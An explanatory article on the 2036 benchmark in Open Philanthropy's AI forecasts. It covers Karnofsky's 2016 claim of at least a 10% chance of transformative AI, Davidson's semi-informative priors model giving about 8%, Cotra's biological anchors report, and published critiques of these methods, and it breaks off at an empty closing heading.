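# "AGI by 2036": the benchmark date in Open Philanthropy's AI forecasts

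## Why 2036, and what was supposed to happen by then?

Between 2016 and 2022, staff of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, published several estimates of the probability that very advanced artificial intelligence would arrive by 2036. Some of the estimates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can do any intellectual work a human can. Others are for transformative AI, the organisation's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The earliest estimates are fairly close to 10%. The estimates share a target year because the later forecasters wanted to compare their results with a claim in a May 2016 blog post.

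Holden Karnofsky (2016) made that claim in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while Open Philanthropy was preparing to treat AI risk as a major priority. He co-founded the organisation and led it for many years before leaving in 2024. Open Philanthropy chose causes partly by how many people a problem affects and how deeply, and it was willing to fund long shots if success would matter enough. Karnofsky thought AI might be one of the very few developments comparable to the industrial revolution, so how much to spend on its risks depended partly on whether such AI could plausibly arrive soon.

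### The claim

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within the next 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also put the probability at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would put the probability at 1% or more. Both numbers are lower bounds, so they don't set an upper limit or indicate the year by which he thought transformative AI was more likely than not.

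He also acknowledged that the whole attempt at forecasting might be futile. In his view, long horizons, vague concepts and a lack of detailed public analysis were typical of things that are nearly impossible to forecast.

### The grounds for 10%

Karnofsky began with expert surveys, mainly because he expected readers to look for them first. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed the evidence on AI timelines earlier that year and found only one survey without obvious selection problems. In the others, most participants were not AI scientists, or were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been chosen by any objective criterion. The exception was a 2014 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned the 100 most cited living AI scientists about "high-level machine intelligence", a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median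 answer for when the chance would reach 10% was 2024, and the mean was 2034. For a 50% chance, the median was 2050 and the mean was 2072.

Both of the 10% dates fall within 20 years of 2016. Karnofsky did not take the survey at face value, although its dates would more than support his 10% floor, since he regarded high-level machine intelligence as mostly a harder target than transformative AI. He suspected that respondents had answered quickly, without breaking the question into parts. Their dates could be too early if people who answer such questions are unusually keen on the technology, or too late if respondents extrapolated from decades of low funding and overlooked the money and researchers then entering the field. Muehlhauser had noticed that the median date in published forecasts seemed to get about a year later every year. People who have no idea when a technology will come might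 well place it 10 to 50 years off, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval for high-level machine intelligence ran from 10 to 120 years.

A second line of evidence compared computers with brains. Forecasters can estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then extrapolate hardware prices to the year when that much computation becomes affordable. Muehlhauser collected widely varying answers. One method implied that brain-equivalent hardware already cost about $3 an hour. Another implied that machines might compete on cost with a worker earning $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055. He gave this approach very little weight, since estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Hardware trends and expert surveys roughly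 agreed, but they were not independent evidence, because many of the experts had probably seen the well-known hardware extrapolations before they answered.

Karnofsky was influenced most by a long series of conversations with three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) The conversations centred on whether AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights or through a few methods that work almost everywhere. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and the record of AI research were compatible with either, but recent results gave some support to the second. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, had cut the error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. Deep learning had also greatly improved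 speech recognition, learned dozens of Atari games without game-by-game tuning, and contributed to the defeat of a top Go professional in March 2016. He thought there was a real possibility that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more similarly general breakthroughs, would be enough for transformative AI.

To test this, the advisors and three other early-career researchers worked on a document listing "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. A long and varied list would have counted against an early arrival. Karnofsky thought that the list was not clearly long, that many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. He noted that unsupervised learning (learning from data without human-supplied labels) might still prove very hard and slow the field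 down. Taken together, the contributors' subjective estimates implied a probability of 10% or more within 20 years.

The published figure therefore matches the advisors' figure, and this is the weakest part of the case for outsiders. The document was not public. The three main advisors were junior researchers and friends of Karnofsky's, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. He had discussed the conclusions in confidence with other AI researchers and saw few signs that they found them unreasonable, but that is much weaker evidence than agreement. He wrote that he did not expect to convince readers, who would have to become experts or build their own trusted relationships with experts to judge this part of the argument.

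### Objections to the figure

AI researchers had been wrong before. Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and Karnofsky admitted that he might well have believed the forecasts of that period. But researchers had grown more cautious since then, and he thought one bad episode was not enough to overturn the estimate. Karnofsky also addressed the objection that such an extreme event needs extraordinary evidence. He replied that transitions on this scale do happen, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions both fell within roughly the last 10,000 years, and the industrial revolution within the last 300. He accepted that the burden of proof was fairly high, but not that it was overwhelming.

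Karnofsky gave the most space to an objection from his own earlier writing. He had previously rejected "Pascal's mugging" arguments, including some about AI risk, in which a reward is so enormous that even a minute probability of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice. He still held that failing to prove a probability very low does not make it reasonably high. He thought 10% was different because he had investigated the question and could have arrived at a lower number. He would have done so if the open problems had been more numerous and varied, if the advisors' estimates had been more pessimistic, or, to a lesser degree, if surveys or hardware trends had pointed to later dates.

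He added that 10% was within the range where he could tell probabilities apart. As evidence, he named two developments that he gave a 5% chance or less over the same 20 years: meat grown from stem cells that competes with conventional meat in actual demand, and a broad-spectrum cancer drug as effective as Gleevec, which is known for its striking success against certain cancers. He also thought his estimate would not drop below 10% without at least another 6 to 12 months of work.

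This reply answers the charge of mugging, because people routinely plan around one-in-ten risks. It gives less reason to think the right number was 10% rather than, say, 4%. The two comparison cases show that Karnofsky was willing to give low probabilities to exciting technologies, but they are also his own judgments, so they don't test his accuracy.

Open Philanthropy's budget depended on the 10% estimate. Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably have remained a focus area without it, but that he needed it to rank the cause as highly as the organisation was planning to.

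### How the date outlived the post

The date 2036 comes from Karnofsky's phrase "the next 20 years", counted from 2016. None of the arguments above points to anything in particular happening that year.

The year became a regular benchmark when Karnofsky's colleagues began examining the beliefs behind the grants. In the 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he recalled that Open Philanthropy had been making very large decisions about money and talent based on informal conversations, whiteboard sessions and stray Google Docs. Sceptics had nothing to read and criticise. The organisation responded with a project called "worldview investigations", which turned the main premises into long technical reports.

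Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely AGI should seem to someone who knew only the inputs to AI research so far and that nobody had yet succeeded. He reported results for 2036 throughout, "for concreteness and historical reasons", and explained in a footnote that this made his bottom line easier to compare with Karnofsky's 2016 statement. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra had forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train. When she revised her numbers in 2022, she too explained in a footnote that she had picked 2036 to evaluate Karnofsky's claim.

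The two forecasts differ slightly. The 20 years from Karnofsky's post end in May 2036, while Davidson counts to the end of that year. Davidson also assumes no AGI by the end of 2020, so his central estimate of about 8% covers 16 years rather than Karnofsky's 20. In a footnote, he restates Karnofsky's "at least 10%" as more than 10%.

### What would count as arrival

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI. The first is the rough one, AI that precipitates a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second was meant to help a person judge whether the thing had been built, and any one of three conditions satisfies it:

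- AI systems can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, is itself the main driver of such a transition.

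Neither definition strictly implies the other, although Karnofsky thought anything that met the second would quite likely meet the first. The second condition concerns only what the systems can do, while the other two also depend on what happens to the world afterwards, sometimes long afterwards.

That leaves some doubt about what has to be true by 2036. Muehlhauser (2019) resolved part of it in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*. The organisation saw a decent chance that developments in AI over the next few decades would more or less lock in the upheaval, but it did not necessarily expect the upheaval to have run its course by 2036. Similarly, most effects of the industrial revolution were still to come in 1810, but they may have been all but guaranteed by then. Muehlhauser also worried that readers pictured something far too small, because talk of a "fourth industrial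 revolution" had made the phrase sound routine. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution dwarfed the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

Growth in gross world product rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. By analogy with this tenfold acceleration, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would speed up economic growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Growth is now 2–3% a year, so this would mean 20–30%. At 20%, the world economy would double in just under four years. She called this a very extreme standard and noted that most economists consider even 6% growth implausible this century. Software could meet her definition even if slow adoption held actual growth down.

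Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that match any human at practically every cognitive task and cost no more than the human would. The definition doesn't refer to the economy or history, and a collection of narrower systems that together cover all the tasks would qualify. Karnofsky had said in 2016 that transformative AI was mostly the less restrictive concept. AGI would probably be transformative, but a system could also transform the world through superhuman ability in a few important fields while lacking many human skills. So a forecaster should normally give transformative AI at least as high a probability as AGI. Cotra's growth test is harder to rank against AGI because it measures an effect rather than a set of abilities.

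Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) describes transformative AI more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. It introduces and focuses on a third term, PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), which means AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. PASTA resembles the first of the three conditions from 2016 but is more demanding, since that condition required AI to do the scientists' part for only one world-changing technology. It seems less demanding than AGI, because a system could qualify without being good at work unrelated to research. Karnofsky's reasoning, in the 2021 interview, was that once a digital scientist exists, people can copy it and run it faster, so technology that might otherwise take 100,000 years could arrive in ten.

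### Whose estimate was it?

The 2016 post has "Our Views" in its title, but it gives the forecast in the first person singular, and Davidson describes it as something Karnofsky would "personally estimate". Three years after the post, however, Muehlhauser cited it and wrote that "we think" the chance is at least 10%. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy listed the post among its staff's main writings on AI, but said it had no institutional view on AI because its program staff and grantees often disagree.

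In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had held bad beliefs about AI timelines and that those beliefs had controlled its funding. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that had received Open Philanthropy grants. He was referring to Cotra's 2020 median, about 30 years away, and did not accept acknowledging a 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. One commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that a median of roughly 30 years was a fair label for the organisation's view around 2020, but said it left out a great deal of detail. Another quoted the 2016 passage on priorities as evidence that the possibility of early arrival had shaped the grants. Karnofsky replied that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty to motivate urgent action, and that between 2016 and 2022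 he had spent considerable time on what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

Much of this can be true even if the 2024 disclaimer is accurate. The 10% figure could influence funding without staff agreeing on a probability, because the person who held that estimate ran the organisation and had written publicly that the ranking of AI risk depended on it.

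## How does the semi-informative priors report reach 8%?

Davidson asked his readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most accounts treat as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. The person therefore doesn't know what AI systems can do, how they work or what experts expect. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036.

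The answer is a prior, a starting estimate that a forecaster can adjust using evidence the isolated person lacks. Davidson calls it "semi-informative" because it draws only on limited background knowledge, mainly how long other ambitious technologies took to develop.

### Laplace's rule and its problem

The simplest version of the model treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession starts by treating every value of the unknown chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*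 (2022), a visual guide to the model, explains the 2 as a pair of imaginary observations, one success and one failure, added to the real ones. Without them, anything that had never happened would get a probability of zero.

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. If 2021 passes without AGI, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 pass without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

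Davidson rejects this number because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10/11) in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Sixty-four years without AGI don't fully correct this early optimism, because the rule considers no other grounds for doubt. The early predictions also depend on the length of each trial. Two-year trials give an 83% chance of AGI in the first decade, and one-month trials give 99%. In a later exchange with readers, Davidson granted that the optimism before Dartmouth was some reason for a high starting figure, though not one as high as 50%.

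### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson keeps the basic structure and lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes in advance:

- The first-trial probability is the chance, judged before any effort, that the first trial produces AGI. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes determines how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate.
- The regime start-time is the year from which failures count, usually 1956.
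- The trial definition says what counts as one unit of effort, such as a calendar year.

If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial has a 1/(X + n/v) chance of success. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With 0.1 virtual successes the estimate drops to 1/600, which Davidson thought was much too large a drop after an unsurprising run of failures. With 10 it drops only to 1/105. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1, which takes the estimate to 1/150.

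With one virtual success, the terms cancel just as they did for Laplace. The chance of AGI within the next m trials, after n failures, is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

This formula is reconstructed from Davidson's update rule. He doesn't print it, but it reproduces his results. If we count calendar years from 1956, n is 64 and m is 16. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then gives 16/379, or 4%, and 1/100 gives 16/179, or 9%. If the count starts in 2000, there are 20 failures, and 1/100 gives 16/135, or 12%. Setting X to 2, with the count starting in 1956, gives Laplace's 16/81.

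Under this formula, decades of failure have little effect on the estimate when the first-trial probability is low. With X at 300 and no failures, the chance of AGI within 16 years is 16/315, or 5.1%. Sixty-four years without AGI lower it only to 4.2%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures cut it from 94% to 20%. The drop is smaller with X at 300 because a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives even odds of success only after 299 years, so 64 failures are roughly what the forecaster would have expected. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Within this framework, anyone who puts the probability well below 5% must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

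A sceptic could argue that the count should start much earlier because people have been trying to automate their work since society began. If every year since 5000 BC counts equally, the chance by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so Davidson tried weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. This reduced the seven millennia before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3%.

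### Where 1/300 comes from

The result depends most on the first-trial probability. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/50 increases the calendar-year estimate from 1.5% to 12%. To narrow down this probability, Davidson used four reference classes, groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He gave most credence to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 past achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years, but discounted the list because it leaves out failures. His conservative reading was a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. An optimistic reading, 50% within 50 years, corresponds to about 1/50. He set a lower bound of 1/3000, or about a 3% chance in a century.

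Two of the classes give upper limits on the first-trial probability. Scientists in 2020 were working on many technologies that might transform society, and if all of them had high first-trial probabilities, a forecaster would have to expect an implausible number of breakthroughs. Assuming ten such projects and fewer than 0.5 expected successes in a decade, Davidson got a ceiling of 1/100. The other limit comes from how often any technology has transformed work and society, since AGI must be less likely than transformative technology in general. Assuming two such events in history and allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, he got a ceiling of 1/130.

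The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. The data were the best of the four classes, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, and he gave this class the least credence.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. (Epoch AI's guide mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The exercise is better for ruling out extreme values than for choosing between values like 1/300 and 1/150, yet that choice alone changes the calendar-year estimate from 4% to 7%.

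### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand work on AI, so Davidson tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He based it on a model by the economist Charles Jones in which the level of technology, A, rises at a rate of δLA^φ, where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ is less than 1. Each 1% added to total researcher-years then raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He rejected the simpler option of counting each researcher-year as a trial because, in an exponentially growing field, it would concentrate most of the probability in about 20 years, which he thought far too confident.

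To set the first-trial probability, Davidson assumed that the calendar-year results would be right for a field growing at a typical pace, which he took to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of US research from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by about 11% a year for two decades, so each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in a typical field. With about 159 failures by 2020 and about 40 more trials by 2036, the reconstructed formula gives 8%, in line with Davidson's figure. If the typical growth rate is 8.6%, his estimate falls to 5.1%.

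Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Compute is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). To use this definition, he had to convert between compute and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

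He also assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. The largest training run of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. He estimated a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest run by then costs $100 million, and a 13% chance if it costs $100 billion. Averaging the two gave him roughly 10%.

Three further estimates, based on biology, raised this to 15%. The first gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses about 10^24 FLOP, as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. The second gives a 50% chance by about 10^41 FLOP, as much as the nervous systems of animals performed over the whole of evolution, and no chance below 10^21 FLOP, or two weeks of human brain activity. The third spreads an 80% chance evenly over the 20 tenfold increases between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP. Each increase gets 4%, or about 4.5%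 after excluding the part of the range researchers had already covered. The cheaper 2036 training run covers another 3.3 increases, for a 15% chance, and the more expensive one covers 6.3, for 28%.

Davidson acknowledged that these biological estimates depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. They raise the probability of AGI mostly because two of them start counting failures at 10^21 FLOP. Researchers had passed that level only recently, so very few failures count against AGI.

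### Combining the rules

Davidson's final estimate is a weighted average of the rules' estimates, with some weight on AGI being impossible. The weights change as years pass without AGI. Suppose a forecaster initially trusts two rules equally, and one implies a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 while the other implies 25%. If AGI has not arrived by 2020, the first rule should then get twice the weight of the second, 67% against 33%.

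With a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible and one trial per calendar year, raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. If AGI had looked that easy in 1956, 64 years of failure would be a strong sign that nobody can build it.

Davidson's low, central and high estimates use these inputs:

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
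|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start to the count | none | 15% | 80% |
| Starting weight: calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight: researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight: compute | none | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight: nobody can ever build AGI | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
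| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the weights by intuition. He considered the low and high columns quite extreme, because the low one combines several cautious choices and the high one several bold ones. The central column is roughly double the 4% from calendar years because it uses forecasts that AI research would keep growing unusually fast. Epoch AI puts the chance of AGI at 10% by about 2044 and at 50% only after 2100.

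### Reviews and objections

Davidson published the academic reviews of his report along with his responses. The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by saying that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while in other papers the reader has to dig for them.

Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but added that he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He thought Davidson had probably missed some relevant factors, such as the possibility that a government might turn against AI research or that one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out such unknowns and said that readers should treat it as one perspective.

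Halpern objected mainly to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, although a forecaster knows much more about the first. He preferred to keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and to choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret. Davidson answered that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and he gave an example of how Halpern's rule might change a funder's decision. The payoff from investing in AI safety is 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while the payoff from not investing is 1 either way. AGI is far off under four of five equally weighted distributions and near under the fifth. The expected payoff from investing is therefore 3/5, so a forecaster who maximises expected payoff doesn't invest. But the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing,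 so a forecaster who follows Halpern's rule does.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser jointly reviewed the report. When a commenter later described the academic reviews as strongly negative, Davidson replied that the criticisms quoted from Halpern and from Hájek and Strasser were about issues such as excessive precision and the use of a single probability measure. The criticisms did not address whether 8% was too high or too low.

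A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the forum LessWrong made a blunter criticism. The reader argued that the method was "useless" rather than semi-informative because AI research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's report partly answers this. A forecaster can ignore trials and treat the inputs as a direct description of how much time, research or compute AGI might need. The size of a trial also doesn't matter if the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match. If AGI had a 10% chance in the first 20 years, it makes no difference whether those years contain 20 trials or 240. But the forecaster still has to estimate how likely AGI was in some early period, and the reader's doubt applies to that estimate too.

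Another objection is that the trials are not alike. Research builds on earlier research, and AGI had almost no chance of arriving in 1957. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the chance of success within 100 years the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar-year estimate rises from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred, because these models shift probability from early years to later ones. Models in which the achievements must come in sequence are within about a factor of two of the basic model after 50 years.

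These results depend on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. If a forecaster knew in 2020 that three independent ones remained, all of them attempted since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule would give 0.8% instead of 20%. Davidson left out the number of missing achievements because estimating it requires a judgment about the state of AI research. A critic who thinks such judgments are possible has good reason to give Davidson's prior little weight.

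Davidson largely conceded that the inputs are subjective. He published an online tool so that readers could enter their own, and argued that values far outside his ranges have implausible consequences. He also admitted that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his choice of first-trial probability. If it did, he counted the failure to develop AGI so far twice, and his range is too low.

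### What the isolated forecaster misses

In 2021 Davidson thought that ignoring the abilities of AI systems made his near-term probabilities too high. The best systems were still far from AGI, so a better-informed forecaster might have ruled it out for the next few years. When he assumed no AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

The passage of time has the same effect. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left. The calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300 then gives 10/379, or 2.6%, compared with the original 16/379. The numerator is the number of years left, so it drops by one each year, while the denominator stays the same because it includes both past and remaining years.

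That 2.6% would be the same whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or the best systems were one skill short of AGI. The estimates from the researcher-year and compute rules change if the field grows faster than Davidson forecast, but they too depend only on research inputs and whether AGI has been built.

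## How did Cotra and Karnofsky reach their figures, and can the numbers be compared?

Unlike Davidson's isolated forecaster, who knows nothing about how AI systems learn, Cotra based her forecast on how researchers trained neural networks in 2020. She estimated how much compute the same approach would need to produce transformative AI, and when somebody could afford that much. She released her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, warning that the numbers were "very much in flux". She asked readers not to circulate the charts widely, partly because the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

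### How much compute would it take?

Cotra imagined a single trained model, like GPT-3 but far more capable, whose copies together would meet her growth-based definition of transformative AI. A virtual worker that could do any remote job as well as a person would be enough, and she thought a somewhat less capable system would be too. She based her guess about how large such a model must be on the human brain.

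Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra explained that each synapse, a connection between neurons, fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. Neurons are about a thousand times rarer than synapses, so the computation inside a neuron matters little unless it is over a thousand times as much as a synapse does. Cotra then divided the estimate by ten, because the model wouldn't need every human skill, and multiplied it by about a hundred, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The resulting model would use about ten times the brain's computing power.

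Extrapolation from existing language models suggests that a model that large needs about 10^13 training examples. The computation each example requires depends on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. A language model gets feedback on every word, while a model learning the strategy video game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute match first. Nobody knows which case scientific research resembles. Karnofsky pointed out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a model that has learned to add one good sentence to a draft might write a whole essay by repeating the step, without ever training on whole essays. Technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

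Cotra therefore used three ranges of horizon length and added three estimates from biology that don't depend on a brain-sized neural network. Epoch AI summarises the six "anchors" in a guide to her model:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain uses while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
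| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much compute as nervous systems performed over evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Another published summary reverses the weights on short and long horizons, which affects the estimate for 2036 because only the anchors that require less compute could be met that early.

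### From compute to a probability for 2036

Cotra used three trends to estimate what a developer could afford to train. She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's annual output. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

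A rough calculation with these central values shows where the 2036 figure comes from. By then a dollar buys about 84 times as much compute as in 2020, and the largest training run costs about $45 billion, enough for roughly 4 × 10^29 FLOP. After sixteen years of better algorithms, that compute can do as much as 40 to 250 times the amount could in 2020, or between 10^31 and 10^32 FLOP. This is far more than the lifetime anchor requires and slightly less than the central estimate for short horizons. The medium-horizon estimate is hundreds of times higher, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors require much more still. Cotra's model does this calculation with full probability distributions and gives about 17% for 2036.

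That 17% is the chance that somebody could afford the final training run, which differs from the chance that transformative AI exists. Developers might have the money but lack suitable data or training environments, or regulation might stop them. They might also find a cheaper route, such as combining several specialised systems. Cotra thought the obstacles would matter more in the near term and the cheaper routes more in the long term, so she expected the model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI for early dates and underestimate it for dates more than 50 years away.

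Her own stated estimate was slightly lower. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled her 2020 conclusion as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median around 2050 (rounded from the model's 2052), and said it had been close to her overall view. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), a critique written for a competition in finding flaws, gives her best guess for 2036 as 18%. These differences are small next to the range Cotra thought might be defensible, from about 2% to about 45%.

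The weights on the anchors are a more serious weakness. Cotra told Filan they were the most subjective part of the exercise. She had lowered the weight on scenarios where transformative AI was already cheap, reasoning that if it cost only a million dollars, somebody would almost certainly have built it. Giving every anchor equal weight barely changed the median but changed the probabilities for the next five or ten years considerably. She was most confident in the median, but Open Philanthropy cared more about the chance of an early arrival.

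### Does the brain tell us what AI will need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. He used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, then extrapolated the growth in computing power to find the year when a supercomputer would match it. The hardware arrived in 2008 but did not lead to human-level AI.

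In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute they would need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available compute, but they know almost nothing about how much is needed, which is enough to ruin the prediction. He was confident that someone who understood intelligence well could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. Chips can run a long sequence of steps far faster than neurons, most of which fire no more than about 200 times a second, and evolution developed general intelligence too recently to have made it efficient.

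Cotra thought the older forecasts had come out too early because they estimated the price of a computer able to run a brain but underestimated the cost of finding the right program to run on it. Her training estimates include that cost. But she represents growing knowledge as a steady fall in the compute required. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that assumption, because a new idea about how machines learn could cut the requirement suddenly. His objection doesn't support people who doubt that AI will arrive early, and he acknowledged that his own behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

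In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky conceded much of what critics had said. He thought developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training in Cotra's model, and that compute was probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature and give a best guess, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky used it to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could defend. For transformative AI by 2036, he could sympathise with someone who said 40% or 50%, but not with anyone below 10% or above 50%. In a December 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, he objected that Yudkowsky had made the model sound like a prediction that transformative AI would come from current machine learning methods.

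He set the lower limit because Cotra had described plausible ways for the necessary compute to become affordable by 2036, and because profitable AI products might attract enough investment to speed up progress further. He set the upper limit because every early scenario requires several uncertain things to go right. For instance, long-horizon training must turn out to be unnecessary, and researchers must assemble the right data and training environments within 15 years.

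Setting bounds on the probability is more convincing for later dates. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford even very expensive ways of training a brain-sized model by 2060, so Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if nobody had succeeded by then. In 2036 they could afford only the cheap ways, so the lower bound depends on how likely those are to work. Cotra thought 2% might be defensible, well below the lowest figure Karnofsky could sympathise with.

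### Karnofsky's summary

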